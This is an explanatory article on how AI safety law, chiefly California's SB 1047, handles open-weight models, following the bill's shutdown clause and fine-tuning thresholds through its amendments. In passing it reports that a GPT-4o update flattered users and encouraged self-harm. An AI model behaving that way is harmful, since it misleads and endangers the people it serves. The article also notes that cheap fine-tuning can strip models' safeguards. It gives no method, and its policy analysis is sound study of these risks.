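# Open-weight models and the "controlled by a developer" test in AI safety law

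## Open-weight models and what it means to control a copy

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and modify. AI safety laws usually place their duties on the developer, meaning the person or company that trained the model. The developer must test the model, report incidents and sometimes be able to shut it down. These duties suit a company that runs its model on its own servers much better than one that publishes its model, because other people then hold copies that the developer cannot see or stop, and some of them will change their copies.

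American lawmakers have worked on this mismatch since 2024, when California's legislature debated a bill called SB 1047. One device they have used is the control test, a clause that limits a duty to the models or copies "controlled by" the developer. A good deal of everyday AI use depends on how such clauses work. In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of competing models, were all Chinese and all open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). (OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they probably overstate the open-weight share of AI use as a whole.)

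### Weights, fine-tuning and compute thresholds

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine what the model outputs. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The result is a file containing the final weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

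Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which changes its weights. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Fine-tuning can also be used for tampering, which means modifying a model to remove its safeguards or add harmful abilities. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to undo some methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Anyone other than the original developer who changes a model after receiving it is a downstream modifier, whatever the motive.

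Lawmakers have often used compute thresholds to single out the most powerful models. A rule with such a threshold applies only to models whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set the threshold for its reporting duty at 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists both thresholds.

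A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 317 years to reach 10^25 operations, and ten times as long to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would reach 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, 3.8 × 10^25 for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the group's data to pass 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

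### One model, released twice

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (in practice, weights). At first K3 was a hosted model, one that users can reach only through servers run by or for its developer. People used it through Moonshot's website and apps, or through an interface that let other software send requests. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the full weights by 27 July.

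For those eleven days Moonshot had all the powers of a host. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these as monitoring use, limiting how fast any customer sends requests, investigating abuse, cutting customers off, updating the safeguards, and discontinuing the model. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* reports that demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions almost at once. It did this because it was short of computing capacity, but it could also have turned away a customer for trying to build a weapon.

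Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July, as promised. They take up 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on one portable hard drive. The same day, seven companies were offering K3 through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). From then on, anyone with a copy could fine-tune it, remove its safeguards, build it into another product or pass it on, all without Moonshot's knowledge.

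Moonshot kept all its powers over its own service. It can still ban a subscriber, but that subscriber can then open an account with one of the other seven services. After 27 July, Moonshot therefore controls some copies of K3 and not others. If a statute refers to controlling "a model", a court has to work out which copies it means.

Some of the other copies are also under someone's control. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked AI chips. Almost no private user can do that, so most people will use K3 through a host, which can monitor and ban users as Moonshot can. But the law can no longer rely on a single company to do this for all copies at once. Smaller open-weight models need far less hardware, so people may be able to run them without a host.

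The developer also cannot take a release back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2 a few hours after release because its researchers had skipped a required safety test, but several people had already downloaded the files and uploaded them elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts removal from the big download sites as a real barrier to casual misusers,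 though a motivated person can usually find a copy. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

A licence can give the developer legal leverage. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot could in principle insist on safety terms in that agreement. It could then sue a known company for breaking them, which has some value, but it could not switch off the company's copy. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that standard open-source licences such as Apache and MIT grant perpetual and irrevocable rights, so they give the developer even less leverage.

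Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source". Open source in the full sense also means publishing the training code and data, under a licence that does not restrict use. Someone who has only the weights can continue training the model but cannot rebuild it with a different data mixture or architecture. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes this limit as a possible "dead end" for organisations that rely on other people's releases. The distinction matters little for control of a copy, because the weights alone are enough to run the model, alter it and pass it on. It does matter in deciding whether a model like K3 qualifies for a statutory exemption for "open source" software.

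### Duties before release, duties during use, and liability

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour, including by adjusting or halting it. If a developer loses that ability, the legal significance depends on when its duties apply. Duties to test a model for dangerous abilities and publish a safety plan apply before release. Duties of monitoring, shutdown and incident reporting continue while the model is in use. Liability arises only after harm, when an injured person goes to court. One statute can combine duties from different stages. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires risk assessment, risk mitigation and reports of serious incidents for models above its threshold.

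An open-weight developer can meet duties that apply before release, because until it publishes the weights, it holds them just as the developer of a hosted model does. The testing is harder, though. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the developer should measure what a well-resourced outsider could make of the weights, by tampering with the model and testing the result. (Some of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so the industry is partly setting its own standard.) This is feasible, since OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models for harmful purposes in this way and reported that they stayed below its high-capability thresholds. A developer can also release in stages. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to users of its hosted service, and published the weights only after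 completing its safety evaluations.

Publishing a model makes it hard for the developer to meet duties that apply while the model is in use. Shutdown is the clearest example, since no developer can switch off a stranger's computer. Monitoring has partial substitutes. Tse and colleagues suggest watching the modified versions that people post in public and studying abuse of comparable hosted models for clues, but they concede that these methods do not fully replace monitoring. Whether a developer can meet an incident-reporting duty depends on how the duty is drafted. A duty to report known incidents is workable, because the developer can report what it reads about or hears from users. A duty to detect every incident is not, because some will happen on machines the developer has never heard of.

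A control test therefore mainly affects duties that apply while a model is in use. If a law requires developers to be able to shut their models down, a control test limits Moonshot's duty to the copies of K3 on its own servers. Without the test, Moonshot would also have to be able to shut down the copies at other companies, which it cannot do. The test changes very little about a duty to evaluate a model before release, because the developer still controls every copy at that point.

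Liability does not require the developer to do anything to a copy. A court can ask whether publishing was careless given what the developer knew at the time. The developer's later inability to control copies is no obvious defence, since it chose to give up that control. Publication does, however, remove the chance to limit the damage with a repair once the first harm comes to light. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes software suppliers liable without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but applies in full to open-weight models distributed as part of a commercial offering, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it unclear who should be held responsible when a modified copy causes harm.

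### Effective bans, modified copies and incentives

Three questions follow from all this for any law that puts duties on developers.

One question is whether the law is an effective ban, meaning that it allows publishing weights in principle but sets a condition no open-weight release could meet. A requirement to be able to shut down every copy would be an effective ban. A duty before release might also be one if it required safeguards that no later training could remove, because Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A rule is not an effective ban just because it is expensive to follow. A rule that blocks only models that fail a test for dangerous abilities is not one either, since a harmless open-weight model would pass. The law's scope also matters, because a shutdown requirement that starts at 10^26 training operations would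 end open publication of the largest models but not smaller ones.

A "controlled by a developer" test must also settle whose model it is after someone modifies it. According to Counterpoint Research, Hugging Face, the main download site for open-weight models, has counted more than 113,000 derivatives in Alibaba's Qwen family alone. If all of them legally remain Alibaba's models, Alibaba answers for versions it has never seen. If each is a new model with a new developer, and only the new training counts toward a compute threshold, nearly all will fall far below any threshold and perhaps nobody will have the duties. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) considered duties on original developers, duties on modifiers, and reliance on tort law and voluntary guidance in the EU and Britain. They expected that original developers would need some duty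 to limit the risks of modification. They were more cautious about modifiers, who are numerous and often small, and would regulate them directly only where modifiers could still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

A control test seems to reward developers for publishing weights, because their duties during use end at their own servers, while their models may spread much further. An expert interviewed in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how publishing weights turns other companies' computing capacity into part of a model's distribution. Most use of Moonshot's K3 could therefore take place on machines for which Moonshot has no such duties, while a rival that kept its model hosted would have monitoring and shutdown duties for every user. But a developer that publishes weights also gives up revenue when other companies sell its model, as they do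 with K3, mostly at Moonshot's own price. A lawmaker who removes the control test to eliminate the reward may effectively ban publishing weights.

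## The shutdown clause of California's SB 1047, February to August 2024

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill applied to "covered models", which from June meant models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It aimed to prevent disasters such as a biological attack with mass casualties, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. No existing model qualified. The threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any of them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the committee's June hearing.

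The bill required the developer of a covered model, among other duties, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The burden on open-weight developers depended on which copies of a model the definition covered. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists twelve versions of the bill. Lawmakers rewrote the definition on 5 June, on 20 June and again in August, and those revisions produced the control test.

To compare the wordings, suppose a developer trains a covered model and publishes the weights under the Apache licence, and users download them a million times. The developer also sells access to the model through its own service, which runs on rented servers.

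### The April wording: computers held by "a person"

The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model and "all copies and derivative models" on every computer or storage device in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". This included computers "remotely provided by agreement", such as rented servers. A derivative model could be an exact copy, a modified copy or a combination of the model with other software.

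The developer had to have this capability before it started training. The bill waived the duty only for a model with a "limited duty exemption". To get one, the developer had to rule out dangerous abilities, including any the model might have after other people modified it. This wording stayed in the bill until 5 June, so it was in the version the Senate passed by 32 votes to 1.

The problem was the phrase "a person", which the bill defined as any individual, company or other nongovernmental group. Read literally, it would require the developer in the example to be able to stop all one million downloaded copies, and every modified version made from them, wherever they were running. The people who downloaded the model would have no shutdown duty, because the bill's definition of a developer excluded end users and companies that build applications on other people's models.

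No developer could do this. It could package the weights with software that checks in with a central server and stops on command, but the weights are a file of numbers that anyone could load into different software. Read literally, the clause therefore effectively banned open-weight release of any covered model without an exemption. Advocates of open-source models worried at the time that only closed models could meet the shutdown requirement, as MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reported.

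Defenders of the bill replied that nobody had meant the definition to reach other people's copies. The rest of the bill gives them some support. Nearly every computer is in some person's custody, so the literal reading would make the phrase about custody, control and possession pointless. The bill gave shutdown duties to both developers and operators of very large computing clusters, so "a person" could mean whichever of them was carrying out the shutdown. The literal reading would also have an odd result for a developer that hosted its model and never published the weights. If somebody stole them, the developer would fall out of compliance, because the thief would count as "a person".

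The wording still fits the objectors' reading better. The bill's cybersecurity clause refers to weights escaping from "the developer's custody", so the drafters had a narrower phrase and did not use it in the shutdown definition. It is also hard to see why they would write "all copies and derivative models" if they meant to leave out nearly every copy of a published model.

The defenders were probably right about the intention, and a court might well have agreed with them. But a developer had to decide whether to publish long before any court ruled, and the penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, so a cautious lawyer would have advised against publishing.

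### The 5 June wording: an exclusion for open licences

On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with two parties, the original developer and "a person that operates a computing cluster". It also narrowed the meaning of full shutdown to exclude stopping a covered model that someone had received under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated.

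The exclusion describes an open licence without using the term. Under the Apache licence, the developer doesn't decide who may have the model or negotiate terms with them. The developer in the example would therefore need to be able to stop the model on its own rented servers, but not on the machines of people who had downloaded it.

The exclusion was necessary because the new list of parties was still broad. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of linked machines capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 chips at a thousand trillion operations a second each. Without the exclusion, the developer would arguably have had to be able to stop any stranger's copy of the model running in a data centre of that size.

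Partly open licences would have been a problem. Under Kimi K3's licence, for example, large companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Because Moonshot can refuse or negotiate terms, the exclusion would not have applied to those companies. If one of them had run K3 in a large enough cluster, a developer in Moonshot's position would have had to be able to stop it there. A fully open licence, with no conditions for large companies, would have avoided this.

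The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient" in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. It had a point about the drafting. The exclusion uses two negatives to exempt open licences, and it mentions only "a covered model", which leaves some doubt about modified versions. Its charge of insufficiency is weaker on shutdown, since the exclusion did release the developer from having to stop copies under standard open licences. The Chamber also complained more broadly that developers would be liable for uses of their models that they could not control, and the shutdown definition could not have settled that.

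### From 20 June: "controlled by a developer"

The committee heard the bill on 18 June and approved it with amendments by 8 votes to 0, according to Plural Policy. The amended text of 20 June redefined full shutdown as stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The committee said it wanted to simplify the definition and exclude derivatives outside the developer's control. Another of its amendments probably made some such limit unavoidable. The earlier text exempted derivative models from most of the bill's duties and counted exact copies as derivatives, so a developer could have copied its own model onto different hardware and claimed the exemption for the copy. The committee closed this loophole by making developers responsible for "covered model derivatives" as well as covered models.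 But every download is also a copy, so the bill then needed a way to distinguish the developer's copies from everyone else's.

The result for the developer in the example was much the same as under the 5 June wording, but clearer. Each of the million downloads was a covered model derivative that somebody else controlled, so the developer did not have to be able to stop it. The committee assured the open-source community that models they download "will not contain an immutable kill switch". It also explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, so being able to cut off the servers would be enough.

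The 20 June wording had two flaws. The control limit applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model", and a downloaded copy is arguably both, because its training took more than 10^26 operations. An opponent could therefore still have argued that the developer had to be able to stop all million copies. The words "any of" created the opposite problem, because a developer that could only halt training might have claimed to be capable of a full shutdown.

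The first flaw mattered more than it would have a month earlier because the committee had also abolished the limited duty exemption. Without that exemption, even a developer with a demonstrably harmless model depended on the control limit.

The text of 3 July still had both flaws. The Assembly amended the bill again on 19 and 22 August. The final wording, in the California Legislature's text of 22 August, requires the cessation of "all of" the three items, and the second item now reads "a covered model controlled by a developer". According to FastDemocracy, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

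Under the final wording, the developer in the example must be able to stop any training still in progress and to shut down its own service. It does not have to be able to stop any of the million downloads. An unsigned guide to the August text, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, reads the clause this way. It explains that once a developer has released a model's weights, copies used by other people "are not controlled by the developer". The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) is slightly more careful, and says that the limit exempts "most" open-source models. (The institute is the group behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems.)

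The final shutdown clause therefore did not amount to a ban on open-weight models, although some of the bill's other duties were not limited to what the developer controlled and need separate treatment. However, the clause did nothing about published copies. If the model in the example proved so dangerous that the developer had to close its own service, a million copies would stay in circulation. Under the final text, developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This provision would benefit a power company that relied on the developer's service, but a company that ran a downloaded copy would not need it, because the developer could not cut it off.

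### Other duties with the same limit

The duty to report incidents had a limit based on developer control before the shutdown duty did. The 5 June text required incident reports only for the covered model and any derivatives in the developer's own "custody, control, or possession". The committee shortened this to "controlled by the developer" and used the phrase in other clauses, and later amendments added it to more.

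| Duty or power | Control limit added |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents to the state | 5 June, reworded 20 June |
| Protecting the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | 20 June |
| Certifying compliance every year while the model is in use | 20 June |
| Court orders to modify, shut down or delete a model | 3 July |
| Making sure that staff follow the safety plan | August |

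In most of these clauses, the limit makes little practical difference to an open-weight developer, because it excuses the developer only from things it could not have done anyway. The developer cannot protect a stranger's computer from hackers, has no authority over the stranger's employees, and could not carry out a court order to delete copies on other people's machines.

Incident reporting is different because the developer could have complied even without the control limit. The bill gave it 72 hours to report after it learned of an incident or had good reason to believe one had occurred, and did not require it to look for incidents. Suppose a criminal fine-tunes one of the million downloaded copies and uses it to attack a water utility, and the developer reads about the attack in a newspaper. The developer could easily send the state a report, but under the control limit it apparently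 did not have to, since the criminal's version was a derivative it did not control. The state might have learned of the attack in other ways, but a report could have included the developer's view of how the criminal had altered the model.

The California Legislature's 3 July text also used the idea of control in its rules for cluster operators. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down the resources that were training or running models "under the customer's control". This would have given the company that owned the machines a way to shut down a model, in addition to the developer's. It would have worked on an open-weight model too, if a customer of that size was running one.

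### What "controlled" leaves open

The final text that the California Legislature sent to the governor defines fifteen terms, including "model weight" and "person", but not "controlled". This hardly matters for an ordinary download, because the developer does not control it on any sensible meaning of the word. It is less clear whether the developer controls other copies.

The usual technical definition of control, the ability to adjust or halt a system, would make SB 1047's shutdown clause circular. A developer would have to be able to shut down only the copies it could already shut down. Every developer would comply automatically, and one that wanted less responsibility could remove its own off switch. For the clause to require anything, control has to depend on something else, such as who operates the copy or who has the legal right to decide what happens to it.

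These two criteria can identify different companies when a cloud partner runs the model. The case is easy when the developer only rents the servers. The April and 5 June wordings expressly covered rented servers, as computers "remotely provided by agreement". The final wording dropped that phrase, but a developer that installs its model on rented servers, runs it there and can delete it controls that copy in any ordinary sense.

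Control is harder to determine when the cloud company sells access to the model as its own product. The cloud company then operates the copy, and the developer may have only a contractual right to demand the model's withdrawal. The 5 June wording would have covered this copy if it ran in a large enough cluster, because the parties had negotiated the licence. Under the final wording, the developer could have argued that the cloud company was in control. If a court had accepted that, perhaps nobody would have had a shutdown duty for the copy. The cloud company did not train the model, so it would not have been the developer, and the cluster operator's duty in the July text covered only models under a customer's control. To avoid this gap, a court would probably have had to treat a contractual right to stop the model as control.

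A revocable licence raises a similar difficulty on a larger scale. A developer that publishes weights under a licence it can withdraw at any time has a legal right to make everyone stop using the model, but no practical means of doing so. It could end the licence and sue people who carried on, if it could find them. The bill required the ability to shut down "promptly", and suing large numbers of users would take too long to meet that requirement.

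If a right to revoke a licence counted as control, the developer would have a duty it could not meet, and the clause would effectively ban publication under revocable licences while allowing it under irrevocable ones. That would be a strange result for a safety law, since a revocable licence at least gives the developer some leverage over people who misuse the model. The better reading is that a right to revoke is control only if the developer can enforce it quickly. A developer might be able to do that against a single cloud partner it has a contract with, but not against a million users it doesn't know.

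A stolen copy is an easier case. The developer keeps whatever rights it had in the weights, but it would be odd to say that it controls a copy it neither operates nor can stop. The bill addressed theft separately, by requiring the developer to put in place reasonable protections against intruders, including sophisticated and well-funded ones, before training. It also listed theft of a model's weights as a safety incident. The developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours because it affected the original model, which the developer still controlled. If the thief later used the copy in an attack, the developer could argue that it did not have to report the attack, just as with a downloaded copy.

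Lawmakers could have settled most of these cases in a sentence or two, for example by saying that a developer controls any copy it runs on machines it owns or rents, and any copy it has a contractual right to have stopped on demand. The second part would need an exception for licences open to everyone, much like the one in the 5 June text. In 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used the idea of control again in its amendments to a successor bill, SB 53, but asked developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model "under their control".

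## When a modified copy became a new model under SB 1047

SB 1047's control test limited some of a developer's duties to its own copies of a model. Other duties, such as testing a model before release, also covered versions that other people might make from it. The bill therefore needed a rule for how much someone had to change a model before it became their responsibility. Lawmakers rewrote that rule three times between June and August 2024. Read literally, the final version left most fine-tuned models out of the bill's categories, almost certainly by mistake.

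### April: no upper limit

Under the California Legislature's 16 April text of SB 1047, a modified copy always remained a derivative of the original model. The definition excluded only models trained entirely independently.

The bill's main duties applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so someone who modified an existing model had none of those duties. According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, "All requirements instead fall on the original developer." Unless its model qualified for an exemption, the original developer needed a safety protocol that gave assurance either that the developer would not enable anyone to produce a derivative with hazardous abilities, or that its safeguards would prevent the worst harms.

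That is a defensible way to treat small changes, but the definition put no upper limit on their size. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model that took 2×10^26 operations to train, and trains it for another 10^27. The company has done five-sixths of the total training. Under the April text the result was still a derivative, so the company had no duties under the bill for that model, and the original developer was responsible for abilities it had not created. A large company could have deliberately avoided the bill by starting from another developer's weights.

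### June: a quarter of the original compute, then a fixed amount

Senator Wiener promised to change the bill so that developers would not be liable for a model that someone else had significantly fine-tuned, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The California Legislature's text of 5 June set the threshold for "significantly" at 25% of the computing power used to train the original model. A model fine-tuned with more than that was no longer a derivative.

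The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, had proposed much the same fix, reasoning that below 25%, the original developer "did most of the work" and should bear the consequences. The amendments also required the original developer to give modifiers the information about its training that they needed to work out where the limit lay.

The drawback of a percentage limit is that it rises with the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier could have added up to 2.5×10^26 operations without taking on any duties. A new model trained with that much compute would have been well above the bill's 10^26 threshold.

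It was also unclear under the 5 June text whether the modifier would take on the original developer's duties. A heavily fine-tuned model was no longer a derivative, but it was a covered model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations, and it was unclear whether the original training counted towards that total. If it did not, a modifier who added 6×10^25 operations to the 2×10^26 model would have ended the original developer's responsibility without becoming responsible for the new model.

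The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dealt with both problems in the amendments of 20 June. It replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least that many operations created a new covered model and became its developer. The committee explained that responsibility "switches over" to the modifier at that point.

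The committee doubted its own threshold. The smallest covered models took just over 10^26 operations to train, so their developers had to guarantee that the models would stay safe through further training with nearly a third as much compute. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). According to OpenAI, fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's reported total. The committee's remedy was to let state regulators adjust the compute figures from 2027.

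The bill's compute threshold looks better as a measure of who made a model capable than of who made it dangerous. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the bill's threshold is 15% of that compute. But tampering experiments have shown that removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so fine-tuning well below the threshold can make a model dangerous.

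### August: the $10 million floor

In August the legislature added a cost condition. Under the final text, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if the modifier used at least 3×10^25 operations and the computing power cost more than $10 million. Regulators could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents the dollar minimum as permanent protection for the open-source community in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Without it, more and more fine-tuned models would have counted as new covered models as computing got cheaper.

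The final text defined a developer as the person who performs the "initial training" of a covered model, either from scratch or by fine-tuning above those thresholds. One person had to do enough fine-tuning to pass the threshold alone. Calvin explains that an open model may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and the next modifier should not have to count it. If two companies in turn each added 2×10^25 operations to the same model, neither would become its developer, even though their combined total passed the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary common-law principles to stop people from deliberately splitting up their training, but strangers who happened to build on each other's work would each have stayed below the threshold.

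The fine-tuning rule also applied only to models that were already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that a developer could start with a model just below a compute threshold and then scale it up through fine-tuning. Under SB 1047, a model trained with 9×10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 5×10^25 would have been covered only if a court added the two amounts together.

### Four fine-tunes of one model

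Suppose a developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations at a cost of $120 million, or $6 million per 10^25 operations, and publishes the weights. The model is covered because it exceeds both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold. Three people then fine-tune copies of it. One removes the safeguards with 10^21 operations, one uses 2×10^25 and one uses 4×10^25. Later, after the price of computing has fallen by 80%, a fourth person repeats the 4×10^25-operation fine-tune. The bill measured cost at the start of training or fine-tuning, so the original model stays covered despite the fall in prices.

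| Fine-tuning compute | Cost | Status the sponsors intended | Status on a literal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations | $600 | Derivative | Neither |
| 2×10^25 operations | $12 million | Derivative | Derivative |
| 4×10^25 operations | $24 million | New covered model | New covered model |
| 4×10^25 operations, after the price fall | $4.8 million | Derivative | Neither |

The sponsors' plain-language guide, *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, defines a covered model derivative as any "copy of or modified version of a covered model", with no minimum cost. Anyone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing power "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill". The sponsors clearly intended the original developer to remain responsible for every modified version unless it passes both thresholds.

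The text that the California Legislature sent to the governor instead lists several kinds of derivative, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with changes "unrelated to fine-tuning". Under a separate clause, a fine-tuned copy is a derivative if the modifier used computing power "not exceeding" 3×10^25 operations and that computing power cost more than $10 million.

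The $600 fine-tune is not a derivative because it fails the cost condition, and it is too small to be a new covered model. The $4.8 million fine-tune is too cheap to be a new covered model, and it fails both conditions for a derivative. At the original price, the clause covers only fine-tunes that cost between $10 million and $18 million, or roughly 1.7×10^25 to 3×10^25 operations. After the price fall, it covers none, because 3×10^25 operations cost only $3.6 million.

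The gap first appeared in August. A July summary of the bill by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described any copy fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations as a derivative, regardless of cost. The drafters apparently added the cost floor to the definition of a covered model and then copied the same words into the definition of a derivative. The floor protects small modifiers in the definition of a covered model, but in the definition of a derivative it also removes small modifications from the original developer's responsibility.

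Deleting the words from the derivative clause would have made the $600 fine-tune a derivative again, but not the $4.8 million one, which would still be over the compute limit. A complete fix would have defined a derivative as any modified copy that is not itself a new covered model.

### Whether anyone noticed, and what a court might have done

Nobody seems to have pointed out the gap publicly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) repeated the clause, including the cost condition, without commenting on its effect. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, mistakenly described fine-tuned derivatives as needing "at least" 3×10^25 operations and more than $10 million, which is the test for a new covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos listed both conditions correctly but focused on other loopholes. Mowshowitz went through the whole bill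 for *Guide to SB 1047* and described the intended rule, that below either threshold "the original developer is still responsible". Most of these readers probably knew what the clause was meant to do and read it that way.

The guide also shows why the $4.8 million case is realistic. Mowshowitz presumed that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by January 2027. Read literally, the derivative clause would then have covered no fine-tuned models, a year after most of the bill's penalties would have become available.

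A court would probably have treated the $600 fine-tune as a derivative despite the clause's literal wording. The bill required courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes, and the June text shows what the clause was meant to do. The literal reading also has an absurd result, because removing the safeguards by editing the weights directly, without new training data, would have created a derivative at any cost, while removing them with $600 of fine-tuning would not.

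A court could have reached the same result in two other ways, but either would have made the careful limits on fine-tuning largely pointless. It could have called the $600 version a copy "combined with other software", since almost every model in use runs inside some other software. It could also have held that the version was still a covered model, because its training took more than 10^26 operations in total. Treating the cost condition as a drafting error would have been simpler. That approach would have been harder to apply to the $4.8 million fine-tune, since a court would also have had to disregard the compute limit.

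### Who owed what

On the intended reading, the people who made the $600, $12 million and $4.8 million fine-tunes had no duties under the bill, although other laws still applied to them. Before releasing the model, the original developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, take reasonable care over safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk was unreasonable.

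Because of the control test, nobody had to report an attack carried out with the $12 million version after release, even if its maker was a large company that knew about the attack.

If one of these versions caused a disaster, the original developer was liable only if it had broken a duty and its model had caused or "materially enabled" the harm. According to Calvin's overview, a developer has not materially enabled the harm if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. That defence would rarely help a developer whose $120 million model was fine-tuned for $600. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $12 million for this model, plus damages. The bill also voided any licence terms that passed the developer's liability on to modifiers.

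The maker of the $24 million fine-tune would have had all the duties of a developer, starting before the fine-tuning began. These included writing a safety protocol, protecting the model against theft, being able to shut down its own copies, getting yearly audits and reporting incidents. The Future of Life Institute expected this rule to matter mostly for open-source models. It is unclear whether the maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $2.4 million, based on the fine-tuning alone, or $14.4 million, based on all the training behind the model.

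Even then, the original developer kept some responsibility. Its safety protocol had to describe how its testing dealt with the possibility that someone would use the model to "create another covered model" in a dangerous way.

On the literal reading, the makers of the $600 and $4.8 million versions still had no duties, and the original developer's duties concerning derivatives did not cover those versions. But the developer's protocol also had to cover the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of cost. The gap would have given the developer a legal argument but not immunity, because a court could still have found that the published model itself had materially enabled the harm.

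### Whether small modifiers should have had duties

Exempting small modifiers has practical advantages. Williams and colleagues point out that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all, and that regulation tends to burden small organisations more. Modifiers may also know too little about the original model to identify the risks of changing it. An independent audit of a $600 fine-tune would cost many times more than the fine-tune. A criminal who removes safeguards to attack a power grid would also ignore a requirement to file a safety protocol.

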